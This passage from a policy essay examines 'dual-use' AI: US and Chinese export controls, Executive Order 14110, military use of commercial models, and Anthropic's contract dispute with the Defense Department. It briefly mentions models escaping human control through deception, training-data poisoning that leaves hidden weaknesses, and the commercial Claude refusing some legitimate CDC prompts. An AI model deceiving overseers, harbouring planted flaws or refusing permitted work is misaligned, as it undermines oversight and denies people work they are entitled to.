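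BIS calls the data-centre rule an end-use control, the type the commission favoured in 2019. But the commission wanted to know whether a buyer would use chips for repression, while the 2026 rule depends on where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters and how much computing power it uses. The rule covers a Chinese hospital group that trains a large model to read scans just as it covers a weapons manufacturer. Morrison Foerster describes the wider policy as an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to computing power for frontier models "for military and civilian purposes".

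The rule takes the dual-use claim further than the commission did. If any large civilian AI project might help China's armed forces, there is little point in asking what each project is for. But the rule therefore restricts a great deal of civilian work to reach an unknown amount of military work. The commission had warned about this danger of protecting too much.

### China's draft controls

China has begun to restrict exports of its own AI technology. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, involving large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. Exporters must already register before selling or licensing a listed technology abroad, and state the recipient and intended use. The rest of the proposal was still a draft when public comments closed on 15 November.

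China's Ministry of Commerce gave an explanation close to the dual-use argument for its proposal to add AI and other technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. It told reporters that these technologies were increasingly used in sensitive fields and that other major economies also had controls (金融界, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026).

China's draft lists controlled items, an approach that the commission thought suited AI badly. But some entries define an item by its purpose or its training data. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports proposed bans on exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work. Officials can apply these descriptions without having to find anything military in the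 code.

China's draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The commission had reached the same conclusion about public algorithms. The draft goes further by controlling models and agents that are still private. The commission's reason for not controlling software was that everyone already has it, which does not apply to private models and agents. That reason was stronger in 2021 than it is now, because companies now keep many of the most capable models to themselves.

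The Chinese draft and the American rule treat remote access in opposite ways. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a Chinese company could need permission to deploy a model abroad if the model contains restricted technology, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The United States now restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips even when the chips stay in a third country. Both choices fit commercial interests, since Chinese developers are trying to win foreign users and the American advantage is in hardware.

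### Do the controls work?

NSCAI itself raised the main economic objection to export controls, warning in 2019 that they could cut American companies off from important markets and supply chains. It suggested pairing controls with more research funding. The end of the Diffusion Rule shows that the objection carried political weight, but protests from the affected companies are not a measure of how much harm the rule would have done.

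Critics also argue that controls speed up a rival's own industry. Flynn gave the example of the Chinese supercomputer TaihuLight. When US controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, the builders used a Chinese design, and less than a year and a half later TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world. Intel lost the sale, and the Chinese chip industry gained experience and hundreds of millions of dollars. But a processor that was ready so quickly was probably in development before the ban, so the controls may have done more to give it a customer than to create it.

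Flynn concluded that controls on chips would backfire without strict controls on the equipment used to make them. Milder equipment controls had not led China to develop many substitutes, probably because the machines are so hard to build. Cremean was more sceptical, arguing in 2025 that controls on AI hardware bring limited benefits even when the government carries them out efficiently, and may be counterproductive overall.

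The evidence from 2026 supports parts of both views. Reuters reported, in an article carried by AsiaOne, that American chip controls had so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies were finding workarounds. The data-centre rule indirectly supports both points, because BIS would have had little reason to write it if Chinese companies could not get access to American chips abroad, or if Chinese chips had become good enough to replace them.

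China's chip industry also appears to be getting stronger. China's draft would ban exports of some design technology for advanced AI chips, which suggests that its government thinks the country has chip designs worth protecting. Analysts quoted by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, said China had gone from relying on imported technology to exporting it too. American controls could have caused this, but China was investing heavily in chips before 2022. NSCAI reported in 2019 that a national fund planned to put more than $100 billion into the industry over ten years.

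The controls have probably had some success by the commission's standard of slowing rivals down. But the evidence is about a lead in commercial models, and the commission's aim was to delay military capability. A commercial lead is most relevant to military capability in hacking, where the most capable models matter to armed forces and Chinese companies have been trying to match Anthropic's Mythos. It is much less relevant to cheap drones. Controls on advanced chips and lithography machines do little about weapons that run on public algorithms and consumer hardware, the threat the commission had warned of in January 2021.

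## Commercial AI models in military use and the "dual-use foundation model"

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used "dual-use" in a different sense from the commission's. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" by the harm the model could do, regardless of whether an army wanted or used it.

### How "dual-use" came to mean dangerous

The order uses "dual-use" much as biologists do, to mean that the same technology or research can help or harm people, whether or not the military is involved. Research on how a virus spreads, for example, may speed up a vaccine and also show someone how to start an epidemic.

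A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. To count as dual-use under the order, it had to:

- have learned from broad data, generally without human labelling
- contain at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts in training
- be applicable across a wide range of contexts
- perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it did, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety

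The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests.

Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training, safety tests and protection of the model weights. Until the Commerce Department wrote a technical standard, this duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

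A speech-recognition model with two billion parameters is dual-use in the commission's sense if a hospital uses it to write up doctors' notes and an army signals unit uses it to transcribe intercepted radio calls. It falls outside the order's definition because it is too small and because transcribing speech does not help an amateur build a weapon or break into a network. A large model that could help an amateur make nerve gas, step by step, would meet the order's definition even in a country whose army had given up chemical weapons.

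President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The definition lost its force and the reporting duty ended. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule four months earlier but had not finalized it. In June 2026, Trump addressed part of the same concern by signing an order that created a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of the most advanced models, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

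### The case for separating military from commercial models

While the order was still in force, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) objected in *Mind the Gap* that its definition drew policymakers' attention to hypothetical weapons of mass destruction and away from what armies were already doing with AI in intelligence, surveillance and target selection. Their main examples were Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that the Israeli military has used in Gaza and that depend on personal data. The paper acknowledges that these are not foundation models, but companies were already promoting foundation models for similar work. The defence contractor Primer advertised a system that would write targeting reports from public sources, and another proposal would have used pictures from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E to help Pentagon computers recognise battlefield conditions.

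Almost no model at the time had used enough computing power to reach the order's reporting threshold, so the reporting requirement didn't cover these uses. Khlaaf and colleagues also thought the threshold was a poor measure of danger, because developers could match a large model's abilities with much less computing power.

The criticism is right about the definition but less fair to the administration as a whole, because the order left military and intelligence uses to a separate national security memorandum, which Biden issued in October 2024. But that memorandum governed American agencies' use of AI, and Khlaaf and colleagues also worried about what adversaries could do with models that anyone can use. At least some of the dangers the order described soon became real. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, was skilled at hacking.

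They proposed insulating military AI and personal data from commercial foundation models, because these models learn from huge collections of text and images that include personal information, and attackers can recover some of it just by querying the model. A foreign military could therefore extract information about people from a model trained for shoppers and office workers. Methods for making a model forget particular data did not solve this problem, because they could expose the data they were supposed to remove.

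The other reason is security. Makers of military equipment are normally expected to trace every part, but nobody can fully trace the web pages that a commercial model learned from or the many people who rated its answers during training. An adversary who planted false material on the web, or a rater who marked bad answers as good, could leave a weakness that appears only when the model is in use.

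The security argument, which concerns untraceable training data, is the stronger of the two because it applies to any army that builds a commercial model into a weapon or a command system, whatever it uses the model for. Personal data clearly helps with targeting, but the Gaza systems show this only for data that an army has collected and organised. An attacker can extract only patchy data from a commercial model, and a foreign service would often do better to buy records from a data broker.

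Khlaaf and colleagues conceded that military-only models would still make mistakes and could still leak their data to anyone able to observe their answers. Separating military models from commercial ones would also be expensive. The commission wanted the armed forces to buy commercial AI, and an army that refused to build on it would have to repeat much of the companies' work or accept worse models.

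American policy now follows the commission on this point. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum in June, directs the military and intelligence agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI and to close the gap between the models the public can use and those their own staff can use. As an exception, agencies may build their own models where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.

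### One model, many uses

Even a government that wanted to keep the two kinds of model apart would have trouble showing others that it had. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, a paper by an OpenAI employee, examined how easily one country can tell whether another is using a foundation model for civilian or military purposes. Hickey took the idea of "distinguishability" from Vaynman and Volpe's work on arms control and applied it to four parts of a model's development:

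- **Inputs.** The computing power that runs a climate model can also run simulations for military planning.
- **Capabilities.** A model trained to help with medical diagnosis could be adapted to sort the wounded on a battlefield.
- **Applications.** Software that plans deliveries for a retailer can plan them for an army.
- **Deployment.** Companies' rules about who may use a model, and for what, affect how easily outsiders can guess its purpose.

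In Hickey's account, foundation models make it easier to convert civilian AI to military use. An engineer who wants to turn a narrow program for reading X-rays into one for analysing intelligence has to start almost from scratch, whereas a general model may need only new instructions and some further training. The easier and faster the conversion, the less a rival learns from seeing that a model is in civilian use today, and the more likely the rival is to assume the worst.

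Hickey considered computing power the most promising input to monitor, but not a solution. The paper proposes red lines for military competition, more information-sharing between states, and limits on particular weapons platforms. It also suggests using foundation models to examine evidence of other states' activities. Limits on weapons avoid much of the difficulty because inspectors can count missiles without having to determine how a language model is used.

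The proposal of Khlaaf and colleagues is in tension with Hickey's analysis. If armies used only models built for them, a rival could recognise military AI more easily, but only if it could also check that they weren't secretly using commercial models. Hickey's analysis suggests that a rival usually couldn't check this.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 Anthropic tried to separate permitted from prohibited uses of its model Claude by contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Department of Defense had access to Claude Gov, a version for national security users. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations,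 but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The department did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in all the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote the existing laws.

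On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, which allows the government to shut a company out of defence contracts over dangers such as spying or sabotage. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and by 3 March Hegseth had designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

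Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and gone beyond the statute. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. The majority thought it reasonable for the department to fear that an "overly constrained" model could shut down during an operation, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law's history concerns hostile states rather than a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

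On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. For now, the designation that the appeals court upheld remains in place.

Anthropic's terms never separated civilian from military use. They allowed Claude to help with hacking and spying, but prohibited two government uses that the company thought unsafe or wrong. One of these, mass surveillance of Americans, is not a form of warfare. The term "dual-use" therefore explains why both sides wanted a deal over Claude, but does little to explain their dispute.

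The terms also depended on trust, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the department and could not directly see how it used the model. An analyst searching phone records for a foreign agent might give Claude very similar instructions to one watching Americans in bulk. Hickey wrote about rival states trying to guess each other's intentions, and a supplier that cannot see its customer's work has nearly as much difficulty.

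This lack of control also makes the government's fear of a sudden shutdown less plausible. By August its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, and neither side disputed that Anthropic had no back door into deployed systems. Although a contract clause cannot switch off a model, training can make a model refuse requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The appeals court's worry therefore has some basis in how companies train models, but less in the two prohibitions.

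Supporters of the department say the company had asked for too much. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objected to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders cannot be sure what capabilities they have. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but a weaker reason to treat the company as a potential saboteur, especially as the department kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation.

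The department had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that these companies had never raised such concerns, and in September the department's chief technology officer said that about 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models. The June memorandum strengthens the government's position in future contracts by requiring agencies to make sure that no company can disable a model they depend on, or change it significantly without approval. It also requires them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

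A supplier can therefore separate a model's uses by contract if the customer accepts the terms and keeps to them. The commission had expected the government to struggle to attract AI companies, but here a company was eager to sell and the government preferred going without the product to accepting two conditions on its use. European companies would have to rely on their contracts too, because the European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

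### Is the concept too vague, or falsely neutral?

In an April 2026 Chatham House paper, Katja Bego described the term "dual-use" as somewhat ill-defined. Its basic definition is clear enough, but most of the difficulty arises when officials have to apply it.

In *Double-edged tech*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, found that none of the widely accepted international frameworks on dual-use goods explicitly listed advanced AI models. The Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU's export regulation cover software made specifically for weapons and exclude software that is generally available to the public. A commercial chatbot that can help with weapons work it wasn't designed for fits neither category well. If a model turned out to be useful for making chemical weapons, either the international body that polices those weapons or an AI regulator might be responsible,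 and CFG could not say which would act first.

Executive Order 14110 defined "dual-use foundation model" more precisely, with a minimum size and a list of dangerous tasks. It achieved that precision by excluding most ordinary military work, including the surveillance and targeting that worried Khlaaf and colleagues. A definition broad enough to include that work would also have covered the hospital's speech-recognition model.

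Other critics find the label "dual-use" misleading because it presents technology as neutral until someone chooses a use for it. They argue that it hides who paid for the research and what those funders wanted. The best evidence comes from *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024). Suchman is the anthropologist who had criticised the commission's pursuit of dominance. The paper directly criticises a different label, "basic research", which the Department of Defense defines as study without specific applications in mind.

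They started with 46,175 calls for research proposals that US agencies published between 2007 and 2023. They kept only PDF files from the Department of Defense, which left 7,187 documents. They searched these by keyword, grouped calls that recurred from year to year, and used software to sort passages into 40 topics. They did this to find documents worth reading closely, so the study does not measure how common each pattern is.

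Calls for basic research often mentioned war. One fellowship funded "blue sky" research but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. An Army call for laser sensing research, addressed to historically Black colleges and universities, suggested that the results could help artillery find targets. The calls also tended to praise progress in a military technology and then name a remaining problem, which justified more funding. Widder and colleagues concluded that the "basic" label lets researchers avoid moral questions about work the department is steering towards military ends.

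The same argument partly applies to "dual-use". If a funder wanted better artillery from the start, it is misleading to describe the sensor as a neutral invention that an army later found useful. But a call for proposals shows what the department hoped to get, not what the researchers built. The objection also fits university research better than commercial foundation models, which companies fund mainly to sell to civilians. For those models, the commission's account of civilian technology moving into military use is more accurate.

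The broad label can still help lawmakers see that civilian progress has military effects. Hickey gives the example of electricity, which was not a weapon but made the warships that adopted it faster, better at communicating and harder to detect. A legislator who thinks of AI only as an industry could vote on data centres or research budgets without noticing that the vote also affects the armed forces. The label is too broad to settle how anyone should vote, and it doesn't address which military uses are acceptable. It is also a reason to examine how military budgets influence civilian research, which the commission discussed much less than the reverse.
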